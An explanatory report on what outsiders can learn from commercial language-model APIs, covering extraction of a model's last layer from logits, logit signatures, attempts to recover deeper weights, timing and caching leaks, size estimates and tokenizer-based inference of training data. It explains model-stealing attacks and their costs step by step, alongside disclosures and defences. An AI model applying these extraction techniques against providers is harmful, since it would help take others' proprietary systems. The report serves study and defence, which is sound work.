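# What access to deployed AI models reveals, and whether it helped Chinese developers catch up

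## What does a user of an AI model see, and what stays hidden?

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run their strongest models on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so customers receive the model's answers but not the model itself. A rival developer with access can save the answers and search them for clues about how the model works, or use them to train its own model. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. What a rival can gain depends on what the answers contain, which is only a small part of what the model computes while producing them.

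### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The software around the model picks one, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of output takes several hundred of these rounds.

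Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write one round as

$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g_\theta(p)).$$

Here p is the text so far, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of the work happens in g, which boils the whole text down to a list of h numbers. That h is the hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width; in Meta's LLaMA models it runs from 4,096 to 8,192. W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the list by the table gives every token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

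$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so even someone who saw every probability could work out only the differences between the logits.

Real vocabularies are much larger than the hidden dimension. LLaMA's has 32,000 tokens, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 has about 100,000. W is still a small part of the model. In the version of LLaMA with 65 billion weights, it holds 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. The full set of weights is more valuable than W because whoever has it can run the model without the company that made it.

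Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace consists of ordinary tokens, which the model produces the same way as any other text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

### How a model gets its abilities

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers feed the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use.

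In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a reasoning model, the examples include long worked solutions as well as final results. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this step a crucial foundation for the model's reasoning ability. An answer saved from somebody else's model has the same form as these examples, which is the main reason a rival would want it.

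In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and the training rewards the good ones. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict human judgements, as *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025) treats RL as pivotal in pushing reasoning to its limits, but researchers still dispute what RL adds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments in which the base model catches up with the RL-trained version when given enough tries at each problem, which suggests that the training only made an existing ability more reliable. It also reports experiments in which the trained model finds solutions that the base model lacks.

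### What the provider sends back

A chat app shows the user the least. The user sees the finished answer and, with some models, a running note on the model's progress rather than the reasoning trace. A cryptographer explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that the text ChatGPT displays is a summary and the trace stays on the server.

A coding tool shows more because the model also takes actions. The model sends requests to open a file, run a test or change a line. The tool carries them out on the customer's machine and returns the results, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, also describes short progress updates between actions. One sample update says that a retry routine never refreshes an expired login token, then names the file to edit. Models that operate a computer screen return their actions in equally readable form.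 OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists clicks with their coordinates, keystrokes and scrolling. A provider can hide the reasoning, which nobody outside needs to read, but not the actions, because the customer's machine has to carry them out. A saved coding session is therefore a fairly full record of how the model does a job, without the reasoning behind each step.

The application programming interface, or API, connects the customer's own software to the model. It suits bulk collection because a program can send requests around the clock. Providers count traffic in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply. Some buyers reach the API through a proxy service, also called a transfer station, which resells access and hides who is using it.

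An API can also return some of the model's probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a customer can request log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The customer can also add a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100, to the logit of a chosen token. Twenty tokens is a small fraction of a vocabulary of 100,000, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned the complete logits.

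Even the twenty log probabilities are getting harder to obtain. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists log probabilities and logit bias among the features that reasoning models do not support. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported still getting some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning switched off. Users cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so this method probably doesn't work on OpenAI's flagship models.

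The reasoning trace used to be easier to get. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells Claude. Customers who wanted Claude 4's full reasoning had to ask an account manager, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's newest models return no reasoning text unless the customer requests a summary, which a different model writes, and no setting returns the original. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement.

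The customer receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software sends back unread with the next request so that the model can continue from it. All three companies charge for the hidden tokens. In a sample reply that Microsoft published, GPT-5 used 2,919 tokens to give advice about a first programming project, and 1,792 of them were hidden reasoning.

Developers hide this reasoning partly to keep rivals from imitating their models. OpenAI deletes the encrypted reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or a less capable model. It lists this rule among its "safeguards against distillation" (distillation is training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer, and its API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Microsoft tells customers that trying to extract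 the raw reasoning by unsupported means may break its rules and get them suspended.

The provider keeps everything else hidden: the weights, the lists of numbers inside the model, nearly all of the logits, and the training data and methods. Many providers also don't publish a model's basic dimensions. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing budget, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as the reasons.

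Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so a user can read every logit and every hidden number directly. The user can also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass along the unedited reasoning trace of the company's open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models may still keep the training data secret.

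### What "recovering" a model can mean

In arguments about copied AI models, people use words like "stealing" and "extracting" for rather different achievements.

The most literal way to copy a model is to obtain its weights. Nobody can recover them exactly from the model's answers alone, because infinitely many sets of weights give identical answers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows this for networks built from a common kind of artificial neuron, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the numbers that feed into one such neuron doubles its output, and if the numbers that carry its output onward are then halved, the network behaves exactly as before. Carlini and colleagues prove a similar limit for the last layer of a typical language model. The limit hardly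 matters to a thief, since any of the equivalent sets of weights runs just as well.

A more modest aim is to learn facts about a model's design, such as its number of layers or its hidden dimension (its width). These facts don't give anyone a working model, but a competitor can use them to estimate roughly how large the model is, since wider models tend to be larger overall. They may also help with later attacks. The term "model extraction" covers recovering either weights or design facts like these.

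The remaining option is to copy the model's behaviour without copying its internals. A developer collects answers from a teacher model and trains a student model on them, and the student can have a quite different design. This is called distillation, though the term's meaning has changed. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, traces it to a 2015 technique in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Commercial APIs do not release enough information for that, so an outsider has to train on the teacher's text. Distillation from text alone is also called black-box imitation.

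How good is a copy, then? Jagielski and colleagues separate two standards that are easy to run together. Fidelity is agreement with the original, mistakes included; at its strictest, the copy gives the same output on every possible input. Accuracy is success at the task, whatever the original would have answered. Writing O for the original, Ô for the copy, x for a question and y for its correct answer, a simple version of the two measures is

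$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y].$$

Take an original that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers, including the ten wrong ones, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that gets everything right has those two figures the other way round. The better student is the less faithful one. (For a chatbot the comparison takes more care, because the weighted draw can produce different answers to the same question, and a strict test of fidelity would have to compare probabilities.)

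High fidelity is hard to reach by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) mentions an experiment in which the copier had all of the original's training data and settings, yet the best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%. The remaining disagreement might matter to the attackers Jagielski and colleagues describe, who want a copy to practise on, because a trick that works on the copy is more likely to work on the original if the two share their mistakes. A company that wants a competitive product has no use for the original's mistakes and can settle for accuracy. So even if a Chinese model often disagrees with Claude or GPT, its makers may still have learned from them.

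Access is also useful to a developer who isn't trying to recover anything. A rival's research team can use a strong model to clean up training data, write practice problems, fix code, or grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the last case, the model being trained receives only a score and none of the stronger model's prose. The Interconnects essay counts much of this as distillation too, and estimates that most distillation is fairly benign work of this sort, in which a model uses many tokens to process and refine data the developer already has. Whether to call this work distillation is partly a matter of taste, but it makes it harder to say how much a developer copied.

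The question became a dispute between the United States and China after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces, and in February 2026 Anthropic made its own accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By then the US government had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips for several years. The Interconnects essay points out that getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and that a rival's API is one of the few other ways for a laboratory short of hardware to get more computing power.

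## Can a model's weights be calculated from its answers?

Some of a model's weights can be calculated from its answers. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues calculated the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees. That layer is the table W, which turns a list of h numbers inside the model into a logit for every token. In a large model W holds under 1% of the weights, and researchers have not found a way to calculate the layers below it through a commercial API.

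### Why the last layer leaks

The h numbers that go into W are called the hidden vector. LLaMA 65B calculates 32,000 logits from a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. An outsider who collects the logits for enough different prompts can work out h from them.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

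If the first prompt produces the hidden vector (3, 1), the first logit is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, and the other three are 1, 4 and 5. A second prompt, with the hidden vector (1, 2), gives the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0, and a third, with (5, 0), gives 5, 0, 5 and 10.

The outsider sees only the logits, but can use them to find the hidden dimension. The third list is exactly twice the first minus the second (2 × 3 − 1 = 5, 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, and so on). Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two lists, so the hidden dimension must be two.

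For a real model, write the collected lists side by side as the columns of a table Q. Then

$$Q = W \cdot H,$$

where each column of H is the hidden vector for one prompt. The rank of Q is the smallest number of columns from which weighted sums can produce all the rest. It can never exceed h, because W has only h columns, and it equals h as long as W and H both have rank h themselves. So the outsider keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

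Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is ever an exact weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues handle this with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how far the collected lists spread in each independent direction and sorts the results by size. The first h values are large, and the rest drop sharply to the level of rounding noise. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large values grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048, then stayed there.

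### How much of W comes out

The same lists also reveal W itself, up to a point. In the toy example, the outsider can put the first two lists of logits side by side and use them as a substitute for W:

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 3 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = W \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the substitute, as in W, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. But the individual numbers are wrong, and more prompts would not correct them. A model with this last layer would return the same logits as the original if its hidden vector for the first prompt were (1, 0) instead of (3, 1). The outsider never sees a hidden vector, so they cannot tell the two models apart.

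In general, the outsider obtains W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h table of numbers. Mathematicians call this recovering W "up to a linear transformation". A cleverer method could narrow down G but not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues proved this limit by showing that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, changes in the earlier layers can cancel out a change in the last one.

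For LLaMA 65B, G has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. Even a perfect extraction therefore leaves roughly a quarter of W's 262 million numbers undetermined. By that count, the outsider has determined about 0.3% of the model.

An outsider can do somewhat better because most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places all hidden vectors on a sphere. W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an outsider who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape learns everything about G except a rotation, roughly halving the number of unknowns. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that the rotation stays hidden because turning the hidden vectors one way and W the other leaves every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to find the rotation too. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8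 bits, and only one candidate for W should consist entirely of numbers that fit such a coarse grid. Computers cannot solve this kind of search problem efficiently in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### The extraction from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first tested six open models, where they could check the result. They found the hidden dimension to within one for five of them, including both LLaMA models. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the actual 768, because about a dozen dimensions contribute so little that they disappear at ordinary numerical precision. With the best choice of G, the extracted layers differed from the true ones by an average of 0.0006 or less, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

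Commercial APIs were harder because they did not return full lists of logits, but customers could work out the rest using log probabilities and logit bias together. A customer can add a large bias to an obscure token so that it appears in the visible list, then subtract the known bias from the result. Comparing this with a token that was already visible gives the difference between their logits, and the rank argument requires only these differences.

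With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

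OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI was retiring, and then deleted the data. The often-quoted estimate that extracting the layer from GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000 applies to the cheaper of its two versions.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information about the weights of a deployed transformer. The information had little commercial value, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer.

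The researchers warned every provider they believed to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out. Google's PaLM-2 had been vulnerable to the same attack. The paper lists several possible defences. A provider can stop customers from combining logit bias with log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive, or remove logit bias. It can add noise to the logits, though this lowers quality somewhat. It can also pad the last layer with meaningless extra dimensions. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

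If a provider hides log probabilities but still allows logit bias, an outsider can work out the model's relative logits by measuring how large a bias each token needs before the model outputs it. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California discovered the leak at the same time and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found the sharp drop somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. But they guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty data can only push the estimate up. They also guessed that the model used about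 7 billion weights for each token, as other models of that width do.

This estimate is much less certain than the measurement. The confirmed dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is not a power of two, and neither are two of the four LLaMA widths. Some models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and if this one does, its total could be much larger than 7 billion. OpenAI and Carlini and colleagues know the right answer, but it isn't public.

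### Logits as a signature

Two models with different last layers produce logits in different spaces. Finlayson and colleagues realised that a full list of logits can therefore identify the model that produced it. They took one list from Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published many snapshots from its training. The list lay in the logit space of the snapshot it came from and in none of the others, including those immediately before and after. Customers could use this method to detect when a provider replaces or updates a model without announcing it.

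The ellipsoid gives a stricter test. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared the outputs of four open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Every output matched the model that produced it more closely than any other, by several orders of magnitude.

They call the signature forgery-resistant because an outsider would have to reconstruct the ellipsoid to fake it. That takes about h²/2 lists of logits, where h is the model's hidden dimension, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of h. They reconstructed the ellipsoid for a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. They estimated that the data alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a model with 70 billion weights, the data would cost more than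 $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used, according to a rough extrapolation from much smaller cases. For a large model, then, only the looser recovery is practical, and it leaves all of G unknown.

These signatures can't show that one model was trained on another's output, because the trained model has its own last layer and therefore its own signature. They could expose a company that passes off someone else's open-weight model as its own, at least until the company retrains it slightly.

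### Why nobody has gone deeper

W only multiplies and adds, so simple algebra can undo it. The layers below also contain nonlinear steps, which can change signals out of proportion or set them to zero, and these steps do not preserve weighted sums. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

There is a separate line of research that does recover whole networks. It works on small networks of the neurons described earlier, which turn negative values into zero (ReLU, in the jargon). Imagine a network with one such neuron, which computes

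$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \max(0,\ 2x - 4).$$

The output is zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every unit of x. Someone who can vary x freely will find the kink at 2 and the slope of 6. They can't recover the original 3, 2 and 4, but they can write 6 · max(0, x − 2), which gives the same output for every x.

A larger network has a kink for every neuron. With many inputs, the change in slope along each input direction shows how heavily the neuron weighs that input. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes extracting the network one layer at a time, using each recovered layer to reach the next. A kink looks the same whichever side of it the neuron is switched on, so it does not reveal the sign of the neuron's weights. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), this ambiguity and the number of queries required long kept the method impractical for deep networks, until researchers found a faster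 way to determine the signs. Deep networks are still hard to extract, and the experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) relied on information about the target that a real attacker would not have.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues described further obstacles to extracting the weights of production language models. An attacker must shift the input by tiny amounts to find a kink, but an API customer can only make larger changes, such as replacing "cat" with "car". Many language models also use smooth neurons, which have no kinks, and contain components that the ReLU methods weren't designed for, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens. The API rounds its outputs, which hides small changes in slope. The networks that researchers had extracted by then were also tiny, including one type with three layers and 100 neurons.

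The main obstacle to calculating a model's weights from its answers is that nobody knows a method for doing it. The amount of text required is a smaller obstacle. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information. LLaMA 65B, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up about a trillion bits, so about 70 billion tokens of output could in theory be enough to specify it. The actual number would be considerably higher, because ordinary text is predictable and carries far less information per token.

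Khilar suggests another reason the attack has stopped at one layer, which is that many of the weights below it don't affect the output. In a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table without affecting any logit, because the inputs never used them. The toy model was designed to have very restricted inputs, so the proportion is weak evidence about real models. The explanation also matters less for theft than for exact recovery. A thief doesn't need the weights that never affect an answer, but still lacks a way to find any set of weights that works.

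During 2026 researchers removed several of these obstacles, at least on paper. In January *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed how to recover a single attention head, the smallest unit of attention, in a simplified setting that its authors said had no immediate implications. By August Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, could handle many heads at once. With H heads and inputs of d numbers, their method takes

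$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries. For a layer with 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries, and their proof of exact recovery assumes that every answer is perfectly precise.

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each of which combines attention with a layer of ordinary neurons. In the most complete result so far, dated 3 December, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered an entire block with just over a million weights (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). Each answer was a list of 256 numbers, so they needed only about 268,000 queries, or roughly one for every four weights. The method worked on smooth neurons and tolerated rounding. When the block ran in a coarse 16-bit format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

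This is progress on two of the obstacles from 2024, but the setting is still far from an API. Zheng and colleagues could feed the block any numbers they liked in place of tokens, and they read its raw output. They also knew its design in advance, and its weights were random rather than trained. An API customer can send only tokens, and sees the result only after it has passed through every block and the last layer. Zheng and colleagues leave trained models and stacks of blocks to future work. They cite an attack on several stacked blocks that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, but it works on small artificial models, reads the raw output at every position and uses much more precise arithmetic than commercial models do.

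Zheng and colleagues used language models to help with the derivations, proofs and code, so work of this kind may well speed up. But better mathematics alone won't let customers send arbitrary numbers to a model or read its raw outputs.

### What current APIs still expose

The 2024 attack depends on features that providers have been withdrawing. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API offered logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token in June 2025. Together, these were enough to work out the log probability of any other token.

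OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't support logit bias or log probabilities. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of logits without logit bias. The published attacks therefore apply mainly to older or simpler models, which a rival has less reason to copy.

Logit bias still reveals a lot where providers offer it. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) extracted the last layer of a small pretrained model, up to the usual linear transformation, by observing only which tokens it chose. They also found a leak caused by rounding. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing that a user can see. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a bias depends slightly on the size of the original logits. This let them recover the actual logits as well as the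 differences between them. A provider can suppress this leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before applying the bias.

Logits may also help an outsider copy a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the pattern behind the rank argument extends beyond single tokens. A table of a model's logits for many prompts and many possible responses has approximately low rank. The researchers could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), gives an efficient algorithm for learning to reproduce the behaviour of any model with this property, but it too requires logits.

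## What else about a model's design and training data can outsiders work out?

Outsiders can learn about a model's design and training data without seeing any logits. Some clues come from the model's text, and others from how quickly the text arrives or from files that providers publish for customers. Most clues give a rough estimate or a single fact, and few would save a rival much work.

### Response times

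Processing a long prompt takes time, so many providers save the intermediate results, a practice called prompt caching. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the provider can reuse the results for that part and start replying sooner.

A model's design determines whether saved results can be reused when the end of a prompt changes. In a decoder-only transformer, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the results for the start of a prompt stay valid whatever comes next. In a transformer with an encoder, each token in the prompt also draws on later ones, so a new ending changes the results for the whole prompt.

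In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this difference to study text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of numbers. OpenAI had published nothing about the model's design. They sent it prompts of 5,000 random letters, then prompts with the same first 95% and a different ending. The later prompts tended to get faster replies, so the model must be decoder-only if it is a transformer.

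The evidence is strong, since the researchers set a threshold that a result would pass by chance only once in 100 million tests. But a rival building a chatbot gains nothing from the finding, because virtually all chat models are decoder-only.

Caching is more of a problem for privacy. Gu and colleagues detected it at 8 of the 17 providers they tested in autumn 2024. Seven of these shared a cache between customers, so one customer could in principle check whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. The researchers could not reconstruct unknown prompts this way. After they reported the problem, OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between customers. Customers can still test the model's design using only their own prompts.

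### Size

In one early case, outsiders accurately estimated the sizes of commercial models. OpenAI at first did not disclose the sizes of the four GPT-3 models it sold, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, but its paper on GPT-3 listed test scores for eight models of known size. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran the same tests on the commercial models and looked for the closest matches. On a measure of how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, curie and the paper's 6.7-billion-weight model both scored 4.00.

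OpenAI later published an index that supported the estimates for babbage, curie and davinci. A thread on its forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes the index and some much worse guesses from an academic paper. The paper gave babbage 6.7 billion weights instead of about one billion.

EleutherAI could compare models that the same company had trained in much the same way, but benchmark scores now reveal little about size because training methods keep improving. Li (2026) calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size. Prices and speeds are also unreliable guides to size because they depend on the provider's hardware, its profit margin and how many requests it processes together. Estimates based on them can easily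 be wrong by a factor of two.

Li therefore tested models on obscure facts. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store the year in which a minor museum opened, and experiments suggest that each weight can hold only about two to four bits of such knowledge. Li wrote 1,400 questions and used 93 open models of known size to fit the line

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta,$$

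where A is the model's score and N its number of weights. The slope α was 0.159, so a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. Reading the line backwards turns a closed model's score into an estimate of its size, but it also magnifies errors. A score that is five points too high doubles the estimate, because 10 to the power of 0.05/0.159 is about 2.

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li's scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a group of questions to zero, although the paper said it did not. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb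 and LawrenceC did not trust either.

Li replied with twelve versions of the original calculation, whose results for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion weights, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper estimates 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

Refusals can also make these estimates too low. The estimate is about 1.3 trillion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, but Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining more questions, so such estimates are better read as minimums.

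*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a model's minimum size. The method measures how well the model continues sentences from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, since larger models memorise more of them. It placed all 19 ordinary open models within a factor of two of their true size. It was much less precise for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For the 16 open models of this kind, the estimated minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

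Nikolić's minimum for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion weights, while Li's central estimate is 2.2 trillion. The two results are compatible, but together they barely narrow down the model's size. Nikolić's method also requires reasoning to be switched off, so the tests left out Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series, whose reasoning couldn't be switched off.

The table compares some of these estimates with sizes that are now known. The Llama and Nemotron rows show some of Li's worst errors; the method's estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the open models. The size of Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is inferred from what Musk told investors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports him saying that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4.

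| Model | Source of estimate | Estimated weights | Actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | EleutherAI | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| davinci | EleutherAI | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Li | 18 billion | 109 billion |
| Nemotron 70B | Li | 490 billion | 70 billion |
| Grok 3 | Li | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion (Musk) |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Nikolić | at least 111 billion | 1 trillion |

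A rival could use a good estimate of a model's size to judge how much the model costs to run, or to decide how large to make its own. But Chinese developers hardly need to study American models to learn that very large models are worth building. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, and both companies published the weights.

### The mix of training data

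The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, offers a clue to the training data. Developers usually build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters and join the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token. Then they count again and repeat the process tens of thousands of times. The order of these merges depends on the sample's contents. Many providers publish the ordered list of merges, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate their bills.

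Suppose the sample contains only English and computer code, and an outsider wants to know the English share, a. In every 1,000 pairs of English characters, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times, and a semicolon followed by a line break never occurs. In code, the figures are 5 and 25. If the tokenizer's first merge was "th", then

$$30a + 5(1-a) \geq 25(1-a),$$

so a is at least 40%. Now suppose that the semicolon pair came second, ahead of "in", which occurs 20 times in English and 10 times in code. Then

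$$25(1-a) \geq 20a + 10(1-a),$$

so a is at most 43%. Two merges have already narrowed the English share to a few percentage points.

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined inequalities like these from thousands of merges. They first tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. With mixtures of ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The typical error rose to a little over one percentage point for different kinds of English text, which were harder to tell apart.

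They then applied it to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for the tokenizer of the first two generations of Claude. They also estimated that the share of text in languages other than English rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data and web pages about 82%, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% books and 11% web pages from the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix. Part of the gap could also be error, since their method is weakest at separating kinds of English text.

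In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Qwen team estimate how common any individual token was in the hidden sample. Their average error was as low as 3%, but it reached 24% when they calibrated the method on a single, poorly matched kind of text. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows that rare vocabulary entries can reveal whether a particular dataset was in the sample, and that the defences tested so far don't fully prevent this.

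Such a result would be more useful if the tokenizer and the model shared training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) says that several tokenizers, including those of Gemini, DeepSeek and LLaMA, did share training data with their models. The mismatch in books and web pages casts doubt on this claim for LLaMA.

The data mix is probably the most useful of the indirect clues. Developers choose it through long and expensive experiments, and a rival could skip some of these by starting from a competitor's proportions. The rival would still have to find, clean and select the text. A provider can also withhold the tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

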